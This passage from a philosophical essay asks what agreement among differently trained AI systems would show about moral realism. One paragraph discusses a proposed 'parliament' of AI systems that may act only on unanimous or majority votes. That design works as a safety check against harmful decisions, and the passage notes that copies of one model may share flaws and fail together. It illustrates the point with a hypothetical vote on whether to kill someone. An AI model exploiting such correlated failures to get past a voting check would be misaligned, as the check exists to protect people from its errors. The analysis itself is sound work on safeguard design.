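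Dale and Saad propose something that looks similar, a parliament of differing AI systems that can act only if most or all of them agree. To prevent groupthink, the members might have to vote without consulting one another. They illustrate this with three copies of GPT-4 trained to represent different moral outlooks. The copies would be shown invented evidence debunking the belief that early death is bad, then asked whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget, and a single no vote would prevent the killing.

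Their parliament is meant to prevent disasters, which requires only that its members make different mistakes. If each member wrongly votes to kill one time in ten, and their errors are independent, all three will do so one time in a thousand. If they share a flaw, all three could do so as often as one time in ten. Three copies of one model may well share flaws, even if they represent very different outlooks. We would therefore learn less from their agreement than from agreement among three systems with no training texts in common.

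### What a positive result would mean

Suppose the test succeeds, and systems with different training and different initial values come to agree, for reasons that hold up when people examine them, that suffering matters equally wherever someone was born. A moral realist could explain their agreement much as Perrin explained the agreement between his measurements, by saying that there is a fact about whether birthplace matters and that the systems found it by different routes. The result would support the value and, to some extent, realism. It would also answer part of the debunking argument, because agreement that persisted through very different training would be hard to attribute to any one course of training. But a realist couldn't be certain, since all the systems might share some bias that nobody had thought to vary.

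Anti-realists would explain the agreement in different ways. An error theorist could say that the systems had all made the same mistake. People in several parts of the world developed astrology independently, presumably because humans everywhere look for patterns in the sky, but this doesn't make astrology true. A non-cognitivist would say that reflection had led the systems to share an attitude. She might share it too and be glad that they did, but she wouldn't think they had detected a fact independent of all attitudes.

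Street holds that a coherent Caligula has no reason to stop torturing people. A more interesting challenge to this view would come from a system that started out like Caligula and, reflecting without any pressure from its trainers, came to care about its victims. That would suggest that Caligula's values were less coherent than they seemed. Street could accept that Caligula had a reason to stop and still deny that the reason was independent of what he valued.

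An anti-realist hiker could also learn something about herself from the test. If systems with such different starting points all came to accept a value, she might well accept it too after enough thought. Whether that gives her a reason to accept it now depends on how much she cares about what she would think after reflection. She could read the systems' arguments too, and if they persuaded her, the number of systems that had agreed would no longer matter much to her.
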